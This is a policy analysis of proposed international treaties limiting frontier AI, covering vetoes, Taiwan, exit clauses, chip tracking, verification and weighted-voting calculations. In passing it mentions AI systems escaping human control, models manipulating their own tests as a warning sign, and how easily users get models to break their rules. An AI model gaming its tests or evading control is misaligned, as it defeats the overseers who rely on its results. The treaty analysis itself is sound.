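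The clearest legal route is authorisation by the Security Council, which would give Russia, Britain and France a veto as well.

### The risk of war

A clause in the drafts' definitions makes the use of force more likely by treating any developer that exceeds the limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. An unauthorised run the size of DeepSeek-V3's could therefore expose a country to attack, although DeepSeek's model caused no harm on that scale. The proportionality requirement might protect a harmless project, but the state planning the attack would be the first to judge whether it was proportionate.

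It is hard to believe that the United States and China would keep the promise not to retaliate against each other. Neither government would likely accept the bombing of its largest data centres as legitimate under a treaty, and both have nuclear weapons.

Abecassis, one of the November draft's four authors, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition and cites former enemies that united against an urgent common threat. Such a coalition could hold while both governments feared superintelligence more than each other, and Protective Actions between them would become relevant only once one of them no longer did. The short deadlines are meant to give a suspicious state an answer before it feels forced to act. A crisis over a secret project could also happen without a treaty, and the treaty would at least give both sides better information.

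Iran's case suggests that force can make verification harder, since the strikes of June 2025 ended inspections at the bombed plants. A strike on a data centre would destroy the chips, but the developer might already have copied the model elsewhere.

### Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, so the treaty would fail if it did not cover Taiwan. But China claims Taiwan as its territory and would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement modelled on nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Under an AI treaty, Taiwan could likewise declare itself bound and accept routine and challenge inspections.

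The nuclear model covers inspection but not trade. The November draft lets only members own large numbers of AI chips or the factories that make them, and it sets a presumption against selling chipmaking machines to anyone outside a member state. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so any arrangement for Taiwan would have to treat it as a member for trade without calling it one. But selling the machines would still require consensus in the council, so China could block sales to Taiwan.

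The rules on force are a greater worry. China could claim credible evidence of secret chip production in Taiwan and attack a factory there. The draft forbids using Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory, but China could veto any finding that it had done so, and the United States would have promised not to treat a "measured" action as a provocation. Taipei and Washington could accept an arrangement only if it excluded Taiwan from Protective Actions altogether.

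### Rule by two over the rest

Under the November draft, a country such as Brazil would have to list its large chip clusters every 90 days, admit inspectors and punish researchers who broke the rules. It would have no vote, and it would be bound by any amendment that Washington and Beijing agreed on, including one that gave them more power. The paper describes amendments as needing "substantial support from the parties", but the treaty text requires the support of only two.

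Other treaties with privileged members protect the other members more. Non-nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty can vote on amendments, and changes that bind all members of the ozone treaty need at least a two-thirds vote. China would also have to defend joining the kind of "exclusive small circle" it has criticised at the Security Council.

In return, the two powers would pay the whole regular budget, and the council could invite other members to its discussions. Members would also keep the right to own AI chips under supervision. The strongest reply is that the treaty would need more than two members to work. MIRI argues that it could work without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could deter and detect projects elsewhere. That coalition would need the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and South Korea,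 home to two of the main makers of the memory in AI chips. Both countries could demand council seats before joining, and they would probably get them.

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal has no council. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test the models above it, and governments would have to pause any model that an institute judged too dangerous. The United States and China would both have to belong. This spreads power more widely, but each government would be responsible for stopping its own companies. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that an institute might get full access only to models developed in its own country. A government that wanted its leading company to continue would then have a good chance of getting a favourable test result.

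### Leaving the treaty, and ending it

Both drafts have unlimited duration and the same "extraordinary events" exit clause as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but with twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year, the departing state must hand over all its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it remains subject to Protective Actions. These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the nuclear treaty.

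This would seriously deter a small country. But the United States would have to surrender nearly all its AI data centres to leave lawfully, so it would be more likely to break the treaty than to follow the exit procedure. The November draft also requires the council to approve who takes control of the hardware, and a departing council member would still have its veto. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea, and they suggest hardware locks and shared shutdown switches as stronger options.

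Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments would not sign without a clear way out. He surveyed nine arms-control and environmental agreements and found none that specified when its goal would count as achieved. Most only set out how a dissatisfied member could leave. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any member end it for everyone after about 14 years, on two years' notice, and Japan used that right.

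Finke recommends that limits on training compute end after five years. Before then, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, which the members would have to agree to. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. The compute limit could also rise in steps instead of disappearing at once.

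He considers several ways to decide when the limits can safely be relaxed. An expert panel might judge the danger accurately, but governments would dislike handing it the decision. A record free of AI accidents is easy to check but is weak evidence about more powerful systems, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. Scher and colleagues list similar goals, including a consensus on how to align superintelligence with human interests, but set no date by which members must reach them.

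Finke's draft requires only four months' notice to withdraw. He imagines a country outside the treaty buying enough chips to catch up with the leaders and starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member bound by a longer notice period could fall behind before it was free to respond. Unlike MIRI's clause, which protects the states that remain, Finke's protects the state that leaves. He would drop the exit clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

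The two approaches also differ in who benefits from a deadlock. Under the November draft, the limits stay until both powers agree to raise them, so either can keep them in force as long as it remains a member. Under Finke's plan, the limits end unless the members agree to continue them, so a government that wanted to resume the race could refuse every proposal for five years. It would lose that advantage if his two-year extension were automatic unless both the United States and China voted against it.

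## Enforcement through chips, data centres and the AI systems themselves

The draft treaties limit training by counting calculations, so members can enforce those limits only if they know who has the chips. Chips are easier to track than the materials covered by older treaties. Uranium ore occurs in many countries and many ingredients of chemical weapons have everyday uses, but training a frontier AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a handful of companies can make the best ones or the machines that produce them. A chip can also carry a secret key that identifies it long after the sale, and its designer can build it to stop working unless it has permission to run.

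A treaty could use controls on chips, data centres and AI systems to make some violations physically difficult instead of only punishing them later. This matters most for states that can veto their own punishment. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combine such controls into a "pause button", but concede that some, especially changes to the hardware, are not ready for use.

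| Mechanism | Who can act | If members disagree | Does it exist in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering and tracking chips | Chipmakers and exporting governments | The records stay, but nobody has to investigate a gap | Partly, through sales records and location software |
| Inspectors and sensors in data centres | The inspectorate, while the host government cooperates | Sensors already installed keep running | Inspectors could start now, but most of the sensors are still in development |
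| Refusing chips to non-members | Each supplier country | Each supplier decides for itself | Yes, as American export controls |
| Licences that several states must renew | The states that sign renewals | The chips stop | Only as designs |
| Shut-off switches held by rivals | Each rival alone | The state that wants a shutdown gets it | Not between governments |
| Data centres in third countries | The host government | The host decides | The buildings do, the treaty arrangements don't |

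### Finding the chips

A registry would give every advanced chip a number at the factory and record each later sale. Inspectors could then pick chips at random and ask to see them. If a state had secretly moved 500 of its 10,000 registered chips, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). If it had moved only 100, inspectors would need to sample about 300 for the same chance.

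A chip's response time can also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds must come from less than 500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but cannot speed it up. A chip registered in Singapore but moved to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server. The method fails if someone extracts the key and lets another machine answer. An owner can also disconnect the chip, though that would give inspectors a reason to visit.

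Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software, which customers could choose to install, that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with servers. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, called for compulsory location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. Both serve American export controls, so a treaty would need servers that China also trusted.

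Chips sold before any registry existed are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police combine supply records, mandatory reports, electricity use and whistleblower tips.

### Watching what the chips do

A chip's location does not show whether it is training a new model or running an old one. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants an agreement with China to include data-centre checks that can distinguish the two, according to CBS News' *Rep. Ro Khanna says "international agreement" on AI is needed with China*. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions needs much less traffic between them. A device that measures this traffic can therefore provide evidence of training without reading the content.

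*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a group building verification tools, lists more specific claims that a state might have to prove, such as that a data centre is running only a particular model that has passed its safety tests. The tools include taps on network cables, power monitors, and a way to prove that a machine's memory is empty. To check the memory, the inspector fills it with random data and asks for all of it back, which leaves no room for a hidden model.

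The hard part is checking a rival's work without learning its secrets. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme with two components, simple single-purpose devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. In outline, it could work like this:

1. The devices record random samples of what the chips are doing and seal them with a code that would reveal any tampering.
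2. The operator declares which program and data produced the work.
3. The jointly checked data centre repeats the sampled work from those declared inputs.
4. It reports only whether the results match and whether the work was allowed, then erases everything.

Lawfare explains that cryptographers have worked for decades on methods of this kind, which let one party prove a result to another without showing the underlying data. They have not yet shown that the methods work on frontier training runs at an acceptable cost.

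A treaty could combine security features inside the chips, devices attached to them and information from staff. These are largely independent, so a cheat would have to defeat them all. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and warns that developers' own reports cannot replace outside oversight.

Permanent monitoring would continue during a voting deadlock, unlike a challenge inspection that members have to approve. A government could remove the sensors, as Iran did with the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras, but the other members would know immediately.

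### Refusing chips to outsiders

Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to any state outside the treaty, much as the ozone treaty banned trade in CFCs with non-members. The ban would need no vote once the treaty was in force, but every important supplier would have to follow it. If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines but Japan did not, states outside the treaty would buy from Japan instead.

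Threatening to cut off sales of the best AI chips would put little extra pressure on China, because the United States already bars it from buying them. Treaty members could instead offer to lift the restrictions, but once chips were delivered, those chips would give the seller no further leverage unless they needed permission to keep running.

### Licences, switches and foreign hosts

A chip with an offline licence performs a set number of calculations and then stops until it receives a new permit with valid digital signatures. Each permit works only on the chip it was issued for.

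The treaty could require several governments to sign the licences that keep AI chips running, which would build its voting rule into the hardware. The chips would stop only after three refusals if three of five governments had to sign, but after a single refusal if all five did. That refusal would be a veto that imposes a penalty, whereas a Security Council veto protects the accused state from one. The United States or China could shut down the other's AI industry during a dispute over Taiwan, which would also cut off hospitals and banks that depended on the same chips. Drafters could reduce the risk by requiring licences only for large training clusters, or by letting governments withhold a signature only after inspectors had reported a violation.

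The nearest working precedent for locks on AI chips is the American nuclear bombs stored in Europe, which allied aircraft could carry but only American codes can unlock. But that arrangement is between allies. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied putting kill switches in any of its chips. Beijing would be unlikely to accept American locks without inspecting the design and the factory, and Washington would want the same for Chinese ones. Older chips without locks would also remain in use for years.

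A chip with a remote shut-off switch runs until someone stops it, so it carries on if the connection fails, while a licensed chip eventually stops. If rivals held switches to each other's chips, the threat of retaliation could deter cheating. The switches would also tempt a government to strike first in a crisis, and a hacker who took control of one could cause enormous damage. MacAskill doubted that the United States would accept shared switches even in his proposed project, whose other founders would all be its allies.

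Enforcement through data centres in third countries needs no new technology. A host government can cut the power or seize the machines, and American companies are already building large sites in the Gulf. But an owner that expected a shutdown or seizure could first copy its model to its home country, and a small host would face heavy pressure from the owner's government. Neither great power would put its military systems in a third country's data centres.

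### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states design their AI agents to follow instructions loyally except when an instruction would breach a chosen treaty. An agent ordered to hack another member's power grid would refuse if the treaty prohibited that. The proposal covers agents that governments use and leaves private ones for later work.

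AI agents could be trained to follow the treaty, much as companies already train models to follow written principles. Members would then need less intrusive monitoring of one another's operations, and agents would be less likely to exploit loopholes. An agent could refuse to break the treaty before any harm occurred, and a state could not punish it for refusing. Agents could also carry out the treaty's promises, such as sharing the benefits of AI.

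It is unclear who is legally responsible if an AI agent breaks the treaty. The article recommends treating the agent's conduct as that of the state that deployed it, under an updated reading of the existing rules on state responsibility. It argues that giving agents legal personhood would be unnecessary and could be counterproductive. A government might then blame its software for a violation.

AI agents would also have to interpret the treaty, either by applying the Vienna Convention's general rules or by following rules set in the treaty itself, with a court to settle disputes. The second option is clearer, but members would have to appoint the judges, and one member could block the appointments, as has happened at the WTO. The drafters would also have to decide what an agent does while a disputed clause awaits a ruling. If it obeys its government, vague clauses would have no force until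 the court rules, but if it refuses, a rival government could gain by disputing as many clauses as possible.

The technical weaknesses are more serious. A government could deceive its agent about the facts, or divide a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces for several agents. It could also keep a second model without this training. Other members would then still need to check which model was running, so the proposal would save less monitoring than it first appears. Companies also do not fully control their models' behaviour. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that users could still get frontier models to break their rules fairly easily, and a government has far better access to its own model than any user.

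### "We can't verify"

The strongest objection to all of this came in September 2026 from David Sacks, one of President Trump's main AI advisers. He said on Fox News that China's AI commitments, unlike Soviet nuclear ones, would be impossible to check: "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He also thinks China is "very unlikely to join a global agreement", according to ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*.

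Some people who fear advanced AI much more than Sacks does agree with him about today's verification technology. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, expects a disaster to drive Trump and Xi into emergency talks. He told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology for confidently confirming a Chinese halt does not exist today. He wants the United States to build that technology before the disaster.

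Verification researchers dispute the claim that verification is impossible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, sets out three complementary approaches, one based on oversight, one on proofs and one on infrastructure. It describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more testing. The Oxford Martin School likewise considers some forms of verification workable after more research, but expects little from attempts to regulate AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

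The Cold War comparison supports Sacks's argument less than he suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union began in 1972 by limiting missile launchers, which satellites could count, and did not agree to intrusive inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987. A first AI agreement could similarly cover only the largest data centres, which are hard to hide from satellites. China already admits international nuclear inspectors, which *Local detours on a narrow path* presents as a useful precedent, but China chooses which of its civilian facilities to open to them.

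Sacks is right about 2026 but probably wrong about what a few years of well-funded engineering could achieve at declared sites. Secret sites are harder, because a state can show what its known chips are doing but cannot prove that it has no others.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman proposes a pact that assumes no trust. Wagman is a Harvard fellow who formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models manipulating their own tests, or unusual jumps in computing power. When a sign appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but cheating would have to be easy enough to detect, and its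 consequences severe enough, that complying was the rational choice.

A government does better by complying when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* the loss when caught and *G* the gain from cheating undetected. If the chance of detection is 90%, the loss need only exceed a ninth of the gain, but at 25% it must exceed three times the gain. Even the largest realistic sanction might not deter a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance, because *G* would be so large.

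The FATF, Wagman's former organisation, is an encouraging precedent only for enforcement against smaller countries. It lists states with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat customers from those states with more suspicion. It has listed Iran and the United Arab Emirates at various times, but never the United States or China.

### What weakens chip controls

In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. That amount would buy roughly 5,000 H100s at that year's prices. Scher and colleagues' estimates suggest that intelligence services might miss a cluster of that size. Such a cluster could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 calculations in a little over two days, but would need more than six years to reach MacAskill's limit of 10^27. A stricter limit is therefore much harder to protect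 against smuggling.

China is also making its own chips. Its minister of state security wrote in September that Beijing had developed them in response to American sanctions, The Insider reported. Foreign suppliers cannot withhold these chips or put locks in them, so inspecting the factories under the treaty would require China's consent. The more good chips China can make, the weaker the threat of cutting off its supply. Other countries therefore have a reason to negotiate early, while Beijing has a reason to wait.

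Developers may be able to build powerful models with fewer chips. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, judges the leading Chinese models nearly as powerful as American ones, even though their makers have limited computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the legal limit on computation whenever a model matches an older one's test results with less of it. They want regulators to be able to do this quickly, just as the European Commission can update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. Under MIRI's November draft, either great power could veto such a change.

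None of these controls can reach open-weight models that companies have already released. Anyone who has downloaded one can copy it, adapt it with far less computation than the original training took, and run it on chips that no treaty would register. Chinese companies have built much of their international business on such models, American companies use them, and Scott Bessent wants the United States to produce more of its own, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A treaty could ban the release of more powerful models, but any strong model released before it takes effect would permanently raise the level of AI available outside its control.

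## One AI treaty under different voting rules: a worked comparison

Even a treaty that enforced its limits through chips would need votes, for instance to change a training limit or choose the governments that sign licences. The voting rules in the earlier cases come from bodies with very different members, so this section applies them all to one imagined AI body. It has nine members: the United States, China, the European Union voting as one, Japan, South Korea, Britain, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Japan, South Korea and the EU matter for chips and the machines that make them, the Emirates for data centres, and India and Brazil for population. Taiwan is not a member because China would not accept it as a party, although the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

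### How much computing power each member has

| Member | Share of world AI computing power | Economy in 2025, trillion dollars | Population in 2025, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 30.6 | 345 |
| China | about 10% | 19.4 | 1,410 |
| EU | under 5%, counted here as 5% | 21.1 | 450 |
| India | 1.6% | 4.1 | 1,460 |
| Japan | 2% (assumed) | 4.3 | 123 |
| Britain | 1.5% (assumed) | 4.0 | 69 |
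| South Korea | 1.5% (assumed) | 1.9 | 52 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.5% (assumed) | 0.6 | 11 |
| Brazil | 0.5% (assumed) | 2.3 | 213 |

The economy and population figures are rounded estimates, with economies at market exchange rates. The computing figures are much less certain. The American and Chinese shares come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. It uses customs records and production data to track where AI computing power has gone since 2022, including chips that China makes itself. The EU figure comes from a slide in the bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) that cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The Indian figure comes from an October 2026 Hindi article on the news site ABP Live that gives no clear source for it. The five assumed shares are illustrative guesses that fit within the remainder.

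China's share depends heavily on which chips one counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's list of large chip clusters gave China 15% in May 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as a lower bound. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which would put China's share at roughly 14%. ChinaTalk is confident in its estimate only to within a factor of ten.

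A treaty would also have to decide whether chips count for the state where they are located or the state whose companies own them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, because many are available through the cloud. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, some of it abroad. The distinction applies throughout the supply chain. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but find only one on Swiss territory.

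### Who could pass or block a decision

Dividing each member's figure by the total for all nine gives its share of the votes. The last column averages the other three.

| Member | Votes by computing power | Votes by economy | Votes by population | Votes by equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75.3% | 34.7% | 8.3% | 39.4% |
| China | 10.5% | 22.0% | 34.1% | 22.2% |
| EU | 5.2% | 23.9% | 10.9% | 13.3% |
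| India | 1.7% | 4.6% | 35.3% | 13.9% |
| Japan | 2.1% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Britain | 1.6% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| South Korea | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Brazil | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 2.8% |

Nine members can form 512 coalitions, counting the empty one. Under the equal mix with a simple majority, the United States needs only one of China, India and the EU to win. Those three together have 49.4% of the votes, so they can outvote the United States if any small member joins them. The United States is decisive in 194 coalitions; China, India and the EU are decisive in 62 each, and the other five members in two each. The total is 390, so the United States has 194/390, or 50%, of the voting power on the Banzhaf index with 39% of the votes. China, India and the EU have 16% each, although China has far more votes than the other two.

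The same count for the other rules gives these shares of voting power, rounded to whole numbers:

| Votes by | Majority needed | US | China | EU | India | Other five | Who can act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Half | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | US can pass or block anything |
| Computing power | Two-thirds | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | US can pass or block anything |
| Computing power | 85% | 46 | 28 | 9 | 3 | 14 | US can block |
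| Economy | Half | 34 | 28 | 28 | 3 | 8 | Nobody |
| Economy | Two-thirds | 36 | 15 | 20 | 7 | 23 | US can block |
| Economy | 85% | 30 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 8 | US, China and EU can each block |
| Population | Half | 10 | 26 | 17 | 29 | 17 | Nobody |
| Population | Two-thirds | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | China and India can each block |
| Population | 85% | 10 | 27 | 18 | 27 | 18 | China and India can each block |
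| Equal mix | Half | 50 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 3 | Nobody |
| Equal mix | Two-thirds | 42 | 24 | 13 | 13 | 9 | US can block |
| Equal mix | 85% | 24 | 24 | 20 | 21 | 12 | US and China can each block |

China can block a decision alone under only four of the twelve rules. Two of those weight votes by population, and the United States cannot block alone under either. With a two-thirds threshold, India and China would decide everything together and the other seven members would have no power. The United States would not join under either population rule. The other two rules have an 85% threshold. One weights votes by size of economy, which also gives the EU a veto, and the other uses the equal mix.

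Allocating votes by computing power would be the worst option for China. The American share is so large that a simple or two-thirds majority rule would leave the other eight members as powerless as the minority partners in MacAskill's project, where the United States would hold 52%. With an 85% threshold, the United States would need other members' support to pass a measure, but together they could still outvote China. China could block a measure alone only if the threshold rose to 90%.

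Under the equal mix, any threshold between about 78% and 86% gives only the United States and China a veto. Thresholds this high also make deadlock more likely. If every member voted at random under this mix, half of all proposals would pass by simple majority, but only 7% would pass at an 85% threshold.

Some of these results are fragile. When votes are weighted by economic output, the United States can block a two-thirds vote with only 1.4 percentage points to spare, and it would lose that block if members measured output at purchasing-power parity. The small members' power in the 85% row for computing power depends on the assumed shares. The pattern of vetoes is more robust. Raising China's computing share from 10% to 15% would not add or remove any, though China would then be within a tenth of a point of a block under the 85% rule for computing power. The index also ignores alliances.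 Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU would often vote with the United States, so being able to block a vote would matter less to the United States, and more to China, than the index implies.

### Starting without the United States, or without China

Drafters could also make entry into force depend on the ratifying countries' share of the world's computing power. The United States has 72%, so all other countries together have 28%. The treaty could start without the United States if the threshold were 28% or lower, and without China if it were 90% or lower. Kyoto's 55% would be a strange choice here, because the United States could meet it alone and all other countries together could not.

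Only a threshold above 90% would require both countries. At 91%, the nine members' combined share would exceed the threshold by only 4.6 points, so the EU would also hold a veto unless countries outside the group ratified. The threshold needed would also depend on China's share, which is disputed. It would have to exceed 95% if China has 5%, but only 85% if China has 15%. Naming the two states in the text would be simpler and would not depend on an estimate.

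### Why votes by computing power would reward building more

A treaty that limits training would defeat some of its purpose if members gained votes by adding chips. India had about 320,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, or 1.6% of the world total. Reliance Industries plans a data centre in Jamnagar, India, that Epoch AI lists at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, due in 2027. If nobody else built anything, the site would raise India's share to nearly 7% and more than quadruple its votes. Epoch AI also lists a planned campus in Abu Dhabi at 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, as much as the world had in May 2026, though it calls the figure a very rough estimate.

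Other members would keep building, so each would have to build to avoid losing votes. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Countries' shares of new computing power also change quickly. The United States had 60 to 63% each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, a Banyan Hill investor newsletter that reports Epoch AI's data.

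Countries would gain votes for chips even if nobody used them. India offers data centres a 20-year tax holiday, and Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* finds that India is building computing power faster than it can use it. The extra votes would give governments another reason to offer such subsidies.

One member would also partly control the weights. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for exports of advanced chips to Brazil, the Emirates and several countries in Southeast Asia, with some exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). By refusing a licence, the United States would limit another member's votes.

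One advantage of compute-based votes is that governments would have a reason to declare their chips if only inspected chips counted. Drafters could keep this advantage and reduce the incentive to build more compute by fixing the weights in a base year, as Kyoto did with 1990 emissions, but the votes would then go out of date, as they have at the IMF. Drafters could also cap the largest member's share. Intelsat's 40% cap would cut the US share from 75% and, if the excess were divided equally among the other members, raise China's to 14.9%, which is 0.1 percentage points short of what it would need to block a decision requiring 85% of the votes.

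### Two chambers, and votes without computing power

A chambered rule can let either power block a measure without weighted votes. If the United States and China form one chamber and the other seven members a second, with one vote each and a majority *in favour* required in both, a measure needs both great powers and at least four of the other seven. The United States and China would each have 24% of the voting power, and each of the others about 7%. Under this rule, 12.5% of random proposals would pass, compared with 7% under the equal mix at 85%.

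Under the seabed authority's version, which counts only a majority against a measure, a one-to-one split would block nothing, so neither great power could stop a measure alone. Moving the EU into the first chamber would have a similar effect, since any two of the three could then outvote the third. MIRI's November draft amounts to the first chamber without the second. If the second were added, the two powers could no longer bind everyone else by themselves. That change might be needed to bring in the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

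Rufo Guerreschi, who runs a campaign for a global AI treaty, wants no vetoes at all. In *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* (June 2024), he proposed that a group of states call an assembly to write the treaty, just as two American states began the process that led to the US constitution. Votes would be "initially weighted by population and GDP", partly because three billion people cannot read or have no internet access and so could not take part directly. He gives no formula for the weighting. He considers US and Chinese participation crucial for safety but expects other states to start first, attracted by a jointly owned AI laboratory costing more than $15 billion.

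If population and economy counted equally, China would have 28% of the votes in the nine-member body, the United States 21.5%, India 20% and the EU 17%. No member could block a simple or two-thirds majority alone. Under a two-thirds rule, China, India, the EU and South Korea could together outvote the United States, and China would have 31% of the voting power against 21% for the United States. If decisions required 85% of the votes, each of the four largest members would have a veto. The proposal would give most of the world's people a larger say than any rule based on computing power, but the United States, with 72% of the chips, would have to accept less influence than China, its main rival.

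### What research on voting rules supports

Much of the research on voting rules is about why states choose them, and Forethought's overview summarises three of the main works. Posner and Sykes (2014) predict that states with similar interests will accept voting rules that require smaller majorities, because being outvoted harms them less. They expect the same of states that care more about the future, which tend to be richer. The nine members here differ widely, so the theory suggests they would choose a strict rule.

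Blake and Payton examined about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. They found that small and security-related bodies tended to favour unanimity, but that how democratic the founders were made no significant difference to the voting rule they chose. This finding gives negotiators no reason to expect democracies to accept majority voting on AI more readily than other states.

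Zamora (1980) reported that organisations with weighted votes use special majorities more often and set them higher. He also thought the most efficient agencies were the least democratic but reached the most decisions by consensus. He attributed this to their capable secretariats, objective criteria for decisions, and narrow tasks that do not threaten individual members. An AI body could have objective criteria, such as a count of calculations, but its task would threaten its members much more than lending does. Forethought cautions that Zamora's article is old and not quantitative.

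Forethought tentatively concludes that weighted voting would be feasible among Western allies, since Britain and the Netherlands have joined weighted bodies in which they have few votes. It also tentatively concludes that most of the opposition comes from developing countries. It adds that these conclusions might hold only for lenders or for bodies whose members pay in large sums. Its claim that the United States stayed out of the seabed authority for lack of weighted voting is too simple, since the senators who stopped ratification had other objections as well.

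ITER, the international fusion project, is the closest precedent for weighted voting in a body that includes both the United States and China. Russia, India and the EU also belong. Members' votes are weighted by their contributions, which gives the EU about 45% and each of the others around 10%. But the budget, new members, amendments and the choice of director-general require unanimity, so neither the United States nor China gave up control over anything important. ITER also does not restrict what its members may do at home.

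Forethought's overview associates unanimity with high compliance, and weighted voting with lower compliance and a greater risk that weaker states will be exploited. These claims are theoretical, but the cases here partly fit them, since Russia and China disregard the Iran sanctions that returned over their opposition. However, states tend to demand unanimity when a treaty requires something serious, and they may comply with a unanimous treaty because it requires little, as the Paris Agreement does. Comparing compliance rates therefore can't separate the effect of the voting rule from the effect of what the treaty requires.

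The evidence on legitimacy is a survey of people who work at international organisations. Respondents rated organisations as more legitimate if these were regional, gave outside groups access and encouraged deliberation, and as worse at solving problems if they decided by consensus. The survey measured insiders' opinions, not results, and none of the factors that Forethought lists from it concerns weighted votes. It is a reason to let civil-society groups observe an AI body, but it doesn't show how Brazil would treat a decision it had lost under any of the rules above.

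### The cases by the four questions

The bodies that can impose severe consequences give the United States a veto or a blocking share. The main exception is the WTO's rulings, but the United States disabled the appeals that made them final. Where the United States accepted an ordinary vote, either the body's own penalties were mild, as at the nuclear and chemical agencies, or the United States already favoured the policy, as with ozone. States can lawfully leave almost all of these arrangements with few consequences. Only the ozone treaty's trade ban and the hardware clauses in MIRI's drafts were designed to make leaving difficult.

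The cases differ most in what happens when no decision is made. Delay helped the United States at the IMF and the accused state at the nuclear agency's Board, while deadlock over Iran's sanctions relief helped the accusers.

| Case | Who had to join | Who can block | Default on disagreement | Cost of violation or exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | 44 named states, including the US and China | Any of the 44 can stop it starting | No ban in force, though monitoring runs | None so far; Russia revoked its ratification freely |
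| Kyoto | 55 states with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions | Russia could stop it starting, once the US had left | No limits until enough states ratified | None for Canada, which left |
| Paris | 55 states with 55% of world emissions | No single state could stop it starting | Each state keeps its own target | Loss of a vote on leaving |
| IMF | In practice the US, the main lender | US, on decisions that need 85% | Old vote shares continue | Loss of loans, votes and then membership; exit takes effect the same day |
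| Seabed authority | 40 states, at least seven of them early investors | A majority in any chamber; any council member on mining rules | Recommended mining plans go ahead | Outsiders' mining claims lack international recognition |
| Security Council | The five permanent members | Any of the five | No action, except that Iran's sanctions returned | Sanctions or force, but not against the five |
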